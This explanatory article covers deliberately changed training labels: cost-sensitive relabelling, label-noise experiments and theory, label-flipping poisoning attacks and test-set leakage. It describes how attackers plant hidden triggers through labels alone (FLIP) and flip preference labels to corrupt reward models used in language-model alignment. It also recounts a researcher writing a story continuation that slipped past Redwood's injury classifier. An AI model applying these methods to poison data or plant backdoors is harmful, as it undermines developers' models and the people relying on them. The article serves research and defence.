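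Lee and Barber tested this on simulated data with 50 features, at flip rates from 0% to 20%. With 400 training examples, flipping a small share of labels substantially reduced the logistic loss on test data, measured against true labels, but there was no noticeable benefit with 2,000. This is consistent with their theory, in which the flip rate that gives the best guarantee is proportional to √(d·log n / n) for n examples with d features, so it halves between 400 and 2,000 examples. They leave open whether the error rate improves as well.

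A developer can also add the penalty directly to the training objective, without corrupting any labels. The result is more useful to someone who already has a small data set with a few doubtful labels, because removing them may not be worth the trouble.

The training program can also flip labels itself. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study a method that flips a new, small random share of the labels at every training step. Because the wrong labels keep changing, the network cannot memorise them as it could a fixed set. For a simple two-layer network and data with a weak useful signal, they prove that ordinary training fits the training data but still gets at least 24% of new examples wrong, whereas training with fresh flips brings the error close to zero when the inputs have enough dimensions. When they trained an image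 classifier on photographs with added noise, fresh flips improved its test accuracy, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise.

This method never changes the stored labels, so the flips cannot spread to other data. Huang and colleagues note that the method is equivalent on average to label smoothing, a common technique that replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values such as 0.05 and 0.95, although training can still proceed differently under the two methods.

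*Complexity Induction* (2026) distorts labels in a structured way to teach a network to handle new combinations of familiar elements. This ability appeared only in a simple linear classifier trained on the network's internal features, not in the network's own classifier.

### How the methods compare

For a developer who wants to trade false alarms against misses, the choice looks like this:

| | Relabelling | Weights or resampling | Moving the threshold |
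|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Indirect: a cost ratio of nine to one takes random changes to 44.4% of the harmless labels, or good probability estimates to select the changes | Direct with two classes: the weight is the cost ratio | Direct if the scores are calibrated, otherwise by trial on validation data |
| Calibration | Lost. A formula restores it after random flips at known rates, but not after MetaCost | Shifted, but a formula restores it | Unaffected |
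| Reversibility | Retrain, using a saved copy of the original labels | Retrain or correct the scores | Change one number |
| Risk to later evaluation | Changed labels can reach the test set | Labels stay intact, but duplicates or an altered class balance can reach the test set | None to the labels |

MetaCost does more lasting damage to the scores than random flips do. If 30% of the harmless messages are randomly mislabeled, a message with a 95% chance of being harmful still gets a higher score than one with a 15% chance. MetaCost labels both "harmful", so a model that fits the new labels well scores both close to 1. If the team later decides that a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should rise from 10% to 25%, but the team can no longer tell from the scores which messages fall between those thresholds.

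Relabelling makes most sense when the other methods aren't available. Suppose a hospital uses a training service that accepts only labelled examples and returns a model that outputs a class without a score, so the hospital cannot set weights or move a threshold. With two classes, it could still resample. With several, one weight per class cannot express that mistaking a tumour for healthy tissue is worse than mistaking it for a cyst. MetaCost accepts any table of penalties for different mistakes, and it can estimate probabilities from a learner that gives none by counting how many of the retrained copies predict each class. Relabelling also suits a hospital that needs one small model its staff can read.

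### A very low threshold in practice

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier in 2022 for which misses mattered far more than false alarms. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the setup, in which a language model continued short stories and the classifier had to reject any continuation where someone got hurt. False alarms did little harm because the language model could write another continuation.

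The team asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered continuations and chose the lowest threshold at which quality hardly suffered, rather than starting from a cost ratio. That threshold was between 0.174% and 0.208% for the four versions of the classifier. On a separately labelled test set, each version missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. At higher thresholds, the same classifiers missed significantly more injurious continuations.

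Besides the threshold, two training choices also had an influence. The team repeated injurious examples up to five times and treated examples that annotators had marked "Unsure" as injurious. Annotators of the test set had no "Unsure" option, so some doubtful continuations that the classifier had been trained to flag may have counted as false alarms in the test.

Random relabelling could hardly have produced such a cautious classifier. According to the threshold formula, a threshold of 0.174% corresponds to relabelling 49.91% of the harmless examples, and at 50% the classifier rejects everything. The developer would have to keep the relabelling rate within a range less than a tenth of a percentage point wide.

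Even a very low threshold catches only the injuries that the classifier scores above it. Redwood Research concluded in a later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injurious continuation. After about 40 minutes of trying, one researcher had written a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below all four thresholds. Lowering the threshold further would have caught this example but caused more false alarms. The underlying fault was in how the classifier ranked examples, and neither weights nor random relabelling reliably corrects that.

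### How to judge a steered model

Accuracy is the wrong measure for a model that someone has deliberately made more cautious. If a miss counts as nine units of harm and a false alarm as one, the mistakes of the message classifier discussed earlier total 1,350 units. Once it also flags the 100 borderline messages, they total 1,050. The classifier is now better for this purpose, even though its accuracy has fallen from 94.5% to 94.3%. The comparison has to use the original labels, because some of the new false alarms would count as correct answers on relabelled test data.

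The costs also need checking. Elkan gives the example of a widely used data set on German bank loans that comes with a table of costs. In the table, refusing a customer who would have defaulted costs nothing, while refusing one who would have repaid costs one unit. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money in both cases, so the two entries should be equal, and the bank's profit should appear as a gain from approving good customers. The mistake doesn't affect the best threshold or which of two models is cheaper for the same customers, but it distorts total costs and therefore any claim that a model saves a certain percentage.

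Original labels are a weaker standard when the developer changed them because they reflected discrimination. A model that treats men and women alike will then disagree with some of the biased decisions in the test set, and those disagreements alone will lower its measured accuracy. Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable here. They still score against the original labels, because any alternative requires an assumption about which people the old decisions had wronged, and that assumption would favour methods built on it. They report the gap between the groups alongside accuracy so that readers can weigh the two.

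## What have experiments with deliberately added label noise shown?

To measure the effect of label noise, researchers usually take a data set whose labels they trust, flip some training labels by a known rule, and train a classifier on the result. They then score it on test examples with unaltered labels. Because only the training labels differ between runs, any change in the score beyond ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the flips. The researchers also know which labels are wrong, so they can check whether a method for detecting wrong labels finds them.

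The main weakness of these experiments is that they flip labels by a rule that real mistakes may not follow. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 medical papers and found two common designs. Some researchers injected noise, while others trained on labels that were already unreliable and tested against better ones, for instance from experts. Wei and colleagues recommend the second design whenever such labels exist. They consider flips that depend on the individual example the most realistic, but found few papers that used them.

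They also warn that flipping labels can change the share of positives, as the 10% flip rate did in the earlier message example, so an experiment may measure the effect of class balance as well as the effect of label errors.

### How much noise a learner can tolerate in theory

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed the simplest case, in which every label has the same independent chance ρ of being reversed. The learner has a list of N possible rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share d of all examples has an expected disagreement rate of

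d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

At a flip rate of 30%, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of the examples disagrees with 34%. The correct rule keeps its lead at any flip rate below one half, but the lead shrinks as the rate rises, so the learner needs more examples to detect it. To find a rule with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

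2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

examples. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 13,000 examples at a flip rate of 30% and 212,000 at 45%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a bound that grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it still grows with the inverse square of the distance between ρ and one half.

The learner doesn't need to know the flip rate in advance. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4 as an upper limit on the flip rate, then 3/8, then 7/16, and stops when the best rule's disagreement rate is safely below the limit. Finding the best rule is harder and can take an impractical amount of computation, even when the rules are simple.

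Malicious errors are far harder to tolerate. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives most examples from an honest source, but at random moments receives one from an adversary, who can choose both the example and its label. If the learner is to keep both the false positive rate and the false negative rate below ε, the adversary's share of the examples must be less than

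ε / (1 + ε)

A learner can guarantee error rates below 10% only if the adversary supplies fewer than one example in eleven (9.1%), however much data there is. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose two unusual kinds of message, A and B, each make up 10% of their true class, and one is harmful and the other harmless. If A is the harmful kind, the adversary supplies B messages labelled "harmful" and A messages labelled "harmless". When one example in eleven comes from the adversary, A and B are equally common under each label. The data would look the same if B were the harmful kind, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misses 10% of the harmful messages and flags 10% of the harmless ones.

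Kearns and Li also show that, for a finite set of rules, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels works if the adversary's share of the examples is below ε/4, here 2.5%.

The gap between 9.1% and nearly 50% comes from where the errors fall. Random flips weaken the evidence about every kind of message by the same proportion, without reversing any of it. An adversary can concentrate on the few messages that distinguish two rules, and needs only enough corrupted examples to match the uncorrupted examples of those messages. Attackers who can change only labels are more limited, but they can also choose which messages to mislabel.

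Even without an adversary, label noise can mislead a learner if the noise rate varies between examples. Angluin and Laird give a case in which every item is truly positive. The labels are reversed for 60% of one kind of item, which makes up 10% of the data, and for 48% of the other kind, which makes up the remaining 90%. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are reversed, which is still below half. The correct rule marks everything positive, so it disagrees with that 49.2%. A rule that marks the rarer kind negative disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so the learner chooses it even with unlimited data.

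### Random and structured flips in a text classifier

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label flips with more realistic ones. They trained Laya, a classifier that reads a message and chooses among named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's request. A large language model wrote and labelled all 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages.

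Symmetric noise replaced a label with another option chosen at random. "Confusable-pair" noise always replaced it with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on the original labels gave the highest probability. For example, a question about logging in might always be relabeled as one about passwords. Khan and Misri also used the same labels to train a simple baseline, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and character sequences.

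| Training labels | Laya's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Before rounding, 20% symmetric noise lowered Laya's score by 3.4 points and the baseline's by 6.9. The same amount of confusable-pair noise lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points and the baseline's by 10.1. At 40%, confusable-pair noise lowered the baseline's score by 35.1 points, but Khan and Misri did not train Laya at that level.

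With 20% symmetric noise, training on the 2,818 messages gave the same accuracy as training on an estimated 1,100 correctly labelled ones. With confusable-pair noise, the estimate was about 455. Symmetric noise reduced accuracy more when there were fewer messages. At 20%, it lowered Laya's accuracy by 5.6 points with half the training set.

Structured noise does more harm partly because the wrong labels match each other. Suppose a classifier chooses among twelve topics by a vote among the labels of five similar training messages, and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other eleven topics, they rarely outvote the correct one, and the vote fails about 1% of the time. If they are all the same topic, it fails about 6% of the time.

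Structured noise can also change the best answer for ambiguous messages, even with unlimited data. For example, a message might have a 55% chance of being about logins and a 45% chance of being about passwords. If 20% of login labels become "passwords" and 20% of password labels become "account settings", the probability of the label "logins" falls to 44% and that of "passwords" rises to 47%, so the ideal classifier switches its answer to "passwords". With symmetric noise at the same rate, "logins" would still be the more likely label.

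Khan and Misri did not test whether the concentration of the wrong labels on one option matters more than their plausibility. That would require a run in which each option had a fixed but randomly chosen partner. They also trained only one model per noise setting. The loss at 10% symmetric noise was too small to detect, but their interval includes losses of up to 1.7 points. Other tasks may be more sensitive to label noise. Wei and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which randomly flipping 2% of the labels significantly affected accuracy.

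Khan and Misri's test data offer slight evidence that confusable-pair noise is closer to real mistakes than random noise is. They asked a second language model to label the test messages, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. In 33 of these cases the model was choosing among named options, and in 16 of them it picked the option that confusable-pair noise would have used. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced about nine such matches. However, the count falls from 16 to 11 if the disputed messages are excluded when deciding which options form pairs. The evidence also concerns disagreements between language models, not human mistakes.

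### Why methods for noisy labels can fail

Neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, and many methods for noisy labels rely on this. Early in training, the examples with the smallest loss, meaning those whose labels best fit the network's output, are therefore more likely to be labelled correctly. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on the small-loss examples that the other selects. DivideMix uses the losses to identify examples that are probably mislabelled, then treats them as unlabelled.

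Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tested both methods on a new benchmark called CILN. They created wrong labels with known causes by degrading images, for example with blur or fog, and having four trained classifiers label them. For each image, they used one classifier's answer, chosen at random, as the training label. Low contrast can hide a dog's fur and snout, so that a classifier calls it a cat.

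At noise rates up to about 20%, each method performed similarly on CILN and on PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged images. At higher rates, results on the two benchmarks diverged. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training on undamaged images with the noisy labels.

| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
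|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| CILN, random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| CILN, pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| CILN, glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

At nearly the same noise rates, Co-Teaching was slightly better than ordinary training on the older benchmark but about 16 points worse on CILN. DivideMix's results are harder to interpret because it did worse than ordinary training even on the older benchmark, by 15 points at 11% noise.

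Islam and colleagues attribute the failure to Co-Teaching's small-loss rule. Severe degradation made many kinds of images more likely to get the same wrong label. With random pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. A network can learn such a consistent mistake as easily as a correct label, so the method keeps the wrong labels and may discard correct ones. They also note that a wrong label can look right on a degraded image, but this second explanation is incomplete because Co-Teaching also failed when it trained on the undamaged images.

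CILN's labels were closer than PL-IDN's to human disagreement about images, but the match was closest under mild degradation, whereas the learning methods' failures occurred under severe degradation. Islam and colleagues also tested these methods on only one image collection. Their results show that the noise rate alone does not predict whether a method will work, but they do not show how often human annotators produce this kind of noise.

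### One-sided flips when misses are costly

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied label flips in only one direction in a classifier for telescope images (*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*). The classifier separates real changes in the sky, such as supernovae, from false detections caused by flaws in the images. Missing a real event is usually worse than accepting a false detection, because later stages can remove some false detections and systematic misses can bias cosmological measurements.

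The team trained the classifier without human labels. They inserted artificial supernovae into telescope images and labelled these "transient", then labelled all of the survey's own detections "bogus", although a few were real transients. To test heavier contamination, they relabelled some artificial supernovae as "bogus" until these made up 15%, 25% or 35% of the examples with that label. These contamination shares (β) correspond to flip rates (ρ+) of about 13%, 20% and 26% of the artificial supernovae.

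A flip rate of 26% would raise the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 under the threshold formula, causing more misses. But the team also removed survey detections to keep the two labels about equally common, which cancels the shift for an ideal classifier. The "bogus" class becomes a mixture of false detections and supernovae, and an image fits the "transient" class better than this mixture exactly when it looks more like a supernova than a false detection. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a network memorises the flips or has too little data. It doesn't fully separate these problems, because the training set shrank from 95,157 examples to 30,475 at the highest noise level.

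Ordinary Co-Teaching is risky here because it discards high-loss examples regardless of their label, and these may include unusual but correctly labelled supernovae. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set a separate discard rate for each label to discard more of the unreliable "bogus" examples. They report that performance remained stable under severe contamination. Their test labels came from people who inspected how 306 objects changed over time, so flipping the training labels could not affect them. However, the team selected these objects for clear, repeated measurements, so the results may not carry over to faint events.

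### Clean labels that users would not have

Methods for noisy labels have settings that someone must choose, such as how many examples to discard and when to stop training. Researchers who add the noise themselves have often used the original labels to choose these settings, but the methods' intended users have only noisy labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that many experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, used 10,000 clean examples for this purpose. This can make a method look better than it would be in practice. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), most methods performed better with clean validation labels than with noisy ones, although the paper's main conclusions stayed the same.

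Researchers have also given methods the noise rate. According to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021), most methods that select examples or correct the loss assume the noise is known exactly, but users would have to estimate it, for instance by checking a random sample by hand. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used their knowledge of the added noise to set the discard rate for ordinary Co-Teaching.

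The choice of when to stop can even decide which method wins. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, note that most existing studies report either the best test accuracy reached at any point in training or the average over the last few passes through the data. The first practice turns the test set into a validation set. They compared both with a choice based on noisy validation labels. These are their results for images of bowel tissue with 50% symmetric noise:

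| How the researchers chose the stopping point | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on the test set | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Average over the last few passes | 52.3% | 82.8% |
| Best accuracy on noisy validation labels | 93.0% | 87.7% |

Co-Teaching scores 30 points higher than ordinary training when both run to the end, but has no advantage when both stop at a good time, so its apparent benefit here is mostly protection against training for too long. With 50% instance-dependent noise, however, it scored at least 13 points higher under all three stopping rules.

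Some experiments also used the test set to create the noise. Ma and colleagues generated their instance-dependent flips with a classifier trained on the clean test set. Khan and Misri chose their confusable pairs from results on the test messages, which they acknowledge could exaggerate the harm from confusable-pair noise.

Giving every method the same settings avoids the need for clean validation data, and *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) does this for most settings. But shared settings can favour the methods they suit. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) criticises earlier comparisons for this, because tuning each method properly might have improved the ones that did worse.

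Some newer work tests methods under the conditions users would face. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) tunes its classifiers on noisy validation labels because these are usually all that is available. *LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for weighting training examples, reports an accuracy of 75.2% at 50% symmetric noise whether the validation labels were clean or noisy. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could trust the "transient" labels on their artificial supernovae, so they chose when to stop training by measuring how many of these supernovae the classifier missed. Other astronomers could repeat this check without any human labels.

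## What can an attacker do by changing labels alone?

The researchers in those experiments changed labels at random or by a fixed rule and reported what they had done, whereas an attacker chooses changes that serve the attack and keeps them secret. The attacker considered here supplies some of the training labels but cannot edit the messages or images, the training program or the finished model.

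### Who is in a position to do this

Crowd workers are the obvious potential attackers. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) point out in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that anonymous online workers labelled the 14 million images of ImageNet, a widely used collection. Honest workers make mistakes too, so a colluding group could mislabel images without standing out.

Labels may also come from a model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a catalogue of pitfalls in security research on language models, describes the widespread use of these models to label data for both training and evaluation. Anyone who tampers with the labelling model can influence every label it produces.

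In federated learning, participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own examples and sends the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the server usually cannot see the participants' data, so it has difficulty checking an update. A dishonest participant could tamper with more than labels, but flipping them takes little skill, because the ordinary training program then produces the corrupted update.

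*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators who compare two replies from a language model and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model to earn high scores. An annotator can't rewrite either reply but can mark the worse one as better.

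Kusaka and colleagues calculate how few label flips would produce the reward model an attacker wants. In their main analysis, the reward model scores a reply by weighting a fixed set of features. Different sets of flips produce the same weights if they have the same combined effect on every feature, so the attacker can look for the smallest set. This reduces the number of flips most when the comparisons far outnumber the features. The analysis uses assumptions that favour the attacker, who can see the whole labelled data set and adjust the probability of each label instead of only reversing it.

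Attackers also differ in the errors they want. One may want the classifier to fail as often as possible, while another may want it to fail only on trucks or on a particular group of people. A third may want it to work normally unless an input contains a secret pattern, called a trigger.

### General damage

Deliberate label flipping is an old concern in spam filtering and intrusion detection. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data could subvert a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, and proposed a correction to make the classifier more robust.

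The harm from random flips depends heavily on the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested on 2,000 images with their original labels. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

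| Data and model | Accuracy with original labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | −2.40 | −4.15 | −7.05 |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | −2.75 | −3.55 | −4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | −1.90 | −3.20 | −5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | −5.15 | −6.60 | −6.00 |
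| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, here 100. On MNIST, 1,600 wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, or 15 test images. Its losses don't grow steadily with the flip rate, so chance probably accounts for much of the variation, especially since Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed. The two linear models lost far more. Random flips spread over nine wrong classes don't change the ideal answer at these rates, so the losses must come from limited data and limited models. Combining many trees probably averages out much of the noise.

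Newer models also differ in how well they withstand corrupted labels. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which read a table of labelled examples alongside each new case and so need no retraining for a new task. The researchers relabelled malicious network traffic in the table as benign. With 10% of labels corrupted, both models still classified more than 99% of the test traffic correctly. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, but TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2%, with large differences between the five trials. Because every flip was from malicious to benign, most of the new errors were probably missed attacks.

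Label changes can do much more damage in federated learning. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), 40% of the participants swapped labels in pairs, so that every 0 became a 1 and every 1 a 0, and likewise for the other digits. With plain averaging of the updates, the shared model's accuracy on MNIST was about 50%, compared with 98.7% when a defence excluded the attackers. In nearly all its errors, the model predicted the other digit in the pair. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44% without the defence and 72% with it. About 60% of the labels for each MNIST digit were still correct, so an ideal classifier trained on the pooled data would have given the same answers as before the attack, but plain averaging did not preserve that majority.

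### Errors aimed at one class

Damage on that scale is hard to overlook. An attacker who wants only one kind of mistake can be much more discreet.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme then relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the collection, as "car". Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, up from about zero. Its overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the relabelling.

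A short calculation shows why accuracy reveals so little. Accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test data:

accuracy = (share of cars × recall for cars) + (share of trucks × recall for trucks) + …

If only the recall for trucks changes, all the other terms stay the same, and

fall in accuracy = share of trucks × fall in recall for trucks

Recall on trucks can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so accuracy can fall by at most the trucks' share of the data, which is 2.7 points here.

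The bound assumes that recall for every other class stays the same and that the test labels are correct. If the changed labels also made the network mistake buses for cars, accuracy could fall further. The bound depends on trucks' share of the test set, so if all six classes were equally common there, misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by up to 16.7 points.

Dahme concludes that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors only accuracy, but the bound only limits how far accuracy can fall. It doesn't show that the fall would go undetected. With 10,000 test recordings, the margin of error around an accuracy of 87.6% would be about 0.65 points either way, so a fall of 2.7 points would be easy to detect. It could easily be mistaken for chance variation if the test set were small or the model's accuracy varied a lot between training runs.

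The bound doesn't fully explain Dahme's result either. If the original network had classified every truck correctly, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Perhaps the original network already misclassified many trucks as buses or trams, so its recall for trucks could fall less. Or the changed labels may have made it predict "car" more often, which would have corrected some of its errors on real cars. Dahme does not report the original recall for trucks, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

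The 48 trucks that Dahme relabelled were 26% of the roughly 182 in the training set. As with the artificial supernovae relabelled at the same rate, the threshold rises only to 0.68, so an ideal classifier would lose only the trucks it had been unsure about. The near-total collapse therefore reflects the small network and few training examples as much as the attack. Dahme acknowledges both limits. Some of the counts also need checking, because Dahme reports that a larger version of the attack changed 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained.

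### Errors aimed at a subgroup

An attacker can target a group of similar examples even if the group has no label of its own. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) divided data into such groups and attacked one at a time. On CIFAR-10, adding 126 mislabelled examples raised the error rate on one group to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to normal. Their attacker is stronger than an annotator because it adds new examples rather than changing existing labels. But the attacker doesn't need to change the inputs that the finished model later receives, and the attack also works on members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

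Recall for a class can hide failures on a subgroup, just as overall accuracy can hide failures on a class. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the earlier example are investment scams, and an attacker makes the classifier miss all of them. Accuracy over the 10,000 messages falls by at most half a percentage point, and recall for harmful messages by at most five points. To see the failure clearly, the developer has to measure recall for investment scams separately, which requires first thinking of them as a group.

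### Hidden triggers

The usual way to plant a trigger is to edit training examples. Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to 5% or more of their training images and relabelled those images as one chosen class. The trained models assigned that class to at least 96.7% of test images from other classes when those images carried the square, and often lost little accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers long thought that annotators could not plant a trigger of their choice, because annotators supply only labels and cannot edit the images.

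Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a classifier respond to a trigger by changing labels alone. In their method, FLIP, the attacker first privately trains models on edited images so that the models respond to the trigger. FLIP then searches for label changes that would make a model trained on unedited images develop in a similar way. The victim receives the unedited images with some of the labels changed.

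The trigger in the main experiment was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, meant to make the classifier mistake trucks for deer. Changing 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 (3%) caused this mistake for 99.8% of trucks with the trigger, and changing only 500 caused it for 87.2%. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,500 changes and measured a success rate of 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on the original labels.

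The attack's success depends heavily on which labels the attacker changes. Relabelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many changes as FLIP to plant the trigger, and it reduced accuracy much more. Picking the images that most resembled the wave pattern worked about as badly. FLIP could have changed labels in any class, but Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of its 1,500 changes were to trucks.

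The attack works less well with some triggers and models. With a trigger of three altered pixels, changing 1,500 labels worked on only 29.9% of the trucks. With the wave pattern, success fell to 69.5% on another type of network, and to about 40% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large network already trained on other images. Dey and Islam also tried a small patch in one corner and reached 32.4%, whereas Jha and colleagues had reached 99.9% with patches in all four corners.

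The attacker also needs to know many of the training images and to control the labels of the right ones. A labelling company or someone who can edit the finished label file might be able to do this, but a single crowd worker who receives a random batch rarely could.

A labelling model is a more natural route for the attack, since it labels every training example. Developers often train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary trigger did not pass from teacher to student. It worked on 99.9% of images given to the teacher but only 0.2% of those given to the student, which had learned from unedited images. When they designed the teacher's labels with a version of FLIP, the trigger carried over. These labels can be probabilities instead of single classes, which gives the attacker finer control.

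A trigger can occur naturally in an image. *Clean-image Backdoor* describes an earlier attack on models that list every object in a picture. The attacker changes the annotations only for training images that contain a particular combination of objects, and that combination becomes the trigger.

### Why a correctly labelled test set can miss the harm

If a developer trains on corrupted labels but tests on correct ones, the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the developer may have nothing to compare it with. Dey and Islam could see that FLIP had lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5% because they had also trained a model on the original labels. A victim who has only the corrupted set sees 89.5% and has no reason to expect a higher score.

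Separate rates for each class would have exposed the attack on trucks. Fewer than 80 truck recordings were outside Dahme's training set, which is too few to measure a small change in recall but enough to show that the network recognises almost no trucks.

Those rates do not expose a trigger, because the test images don't contain it. They might still make the developer suspicious. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so if the three points of accuracy lost to FLIP had all come from trucks, recall for trucks would have dropped by about 31 points. The developer would then know that the classifier had a problem with trucks, but not that a faint pattern could make it label nearly all of them as deer.

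A larger test set of ordinary images doesn't help either. To measure the trigger's effect, the developer would have to guess the pattern and add it to test images. The developer can instead audit the training labels, which can reveal many of FLIP's changes.

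## How do changed labels reach the test data, and how can they be kept out?

A correctly labelled test set measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, though it can miss a hidden trigger. Once changed labels get into the test set, it no longer measures that accuracy correctly. They can get in through routine data handling, without an attacker putting them there.

### Changing labels before dividing the data

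Suppose a developer relabels 30% of the harmless messages in the running example as "harmful", and only then sets aside a random fifth of the 10,000 messages for testing. About 540 of the 2,700 changed labels end up in the test set. Whenever the classifier correctly lets one of those 540 messages through, the developer counts it as a miss.

Splitting the data first and changing labels only in the training part keeps changed labels out of the test data. If labels were changed before the split, restoring the original test labels is enough if the flips were random, but not if a method chose them using the whole pool. With MetaCost, for example, the labels of future test examples would influence which training labels change, so the test would no longer be independent of the training.

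Cross-validation makes it easier to test on changed labels by mistake. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. If the relabelling script has already run, each of the 2,700 changed labels is used as a test label once. To prevent this, each relabelled message needs its changed label in the four rounds when it is used for training and its original label in the round when it is used for testing. Cross-validation software often accepts only one column of labels, but the developer can pass it the original column and relabel only the training parts, as part of the training step in each round.

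A developer who sets the test set aside before changing any labels may still draw the validation set from the altered pool. After the split, 8,000 messages remain, and relabelling 30% of the harmless ones changes 2,160 labels. If a tenth of the pool is then used for validation, about 216 of those 800 labels will be changed ones. The final test score still fairly measures the chosen model, but the developer will have chosen that model, or its threshold, for its agreement with the changed labels. The developer can avoid this by separating all three sets before changing any labels and scoring both held-out sets on original labels. Researchers who validate on noisy labels to imitate their users' conditions are not making this mistake, because they do so knowingly and report it.

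### Losing the original labels

None of this helps a team that no longer has the original labels. Suppose the relabelling script overwrites the old labels, and a colleague later draws a test set from the file. The file now contains 3,700 messages labelled "harmful", and the colleague cannot tell which 1,000 had that label originally.

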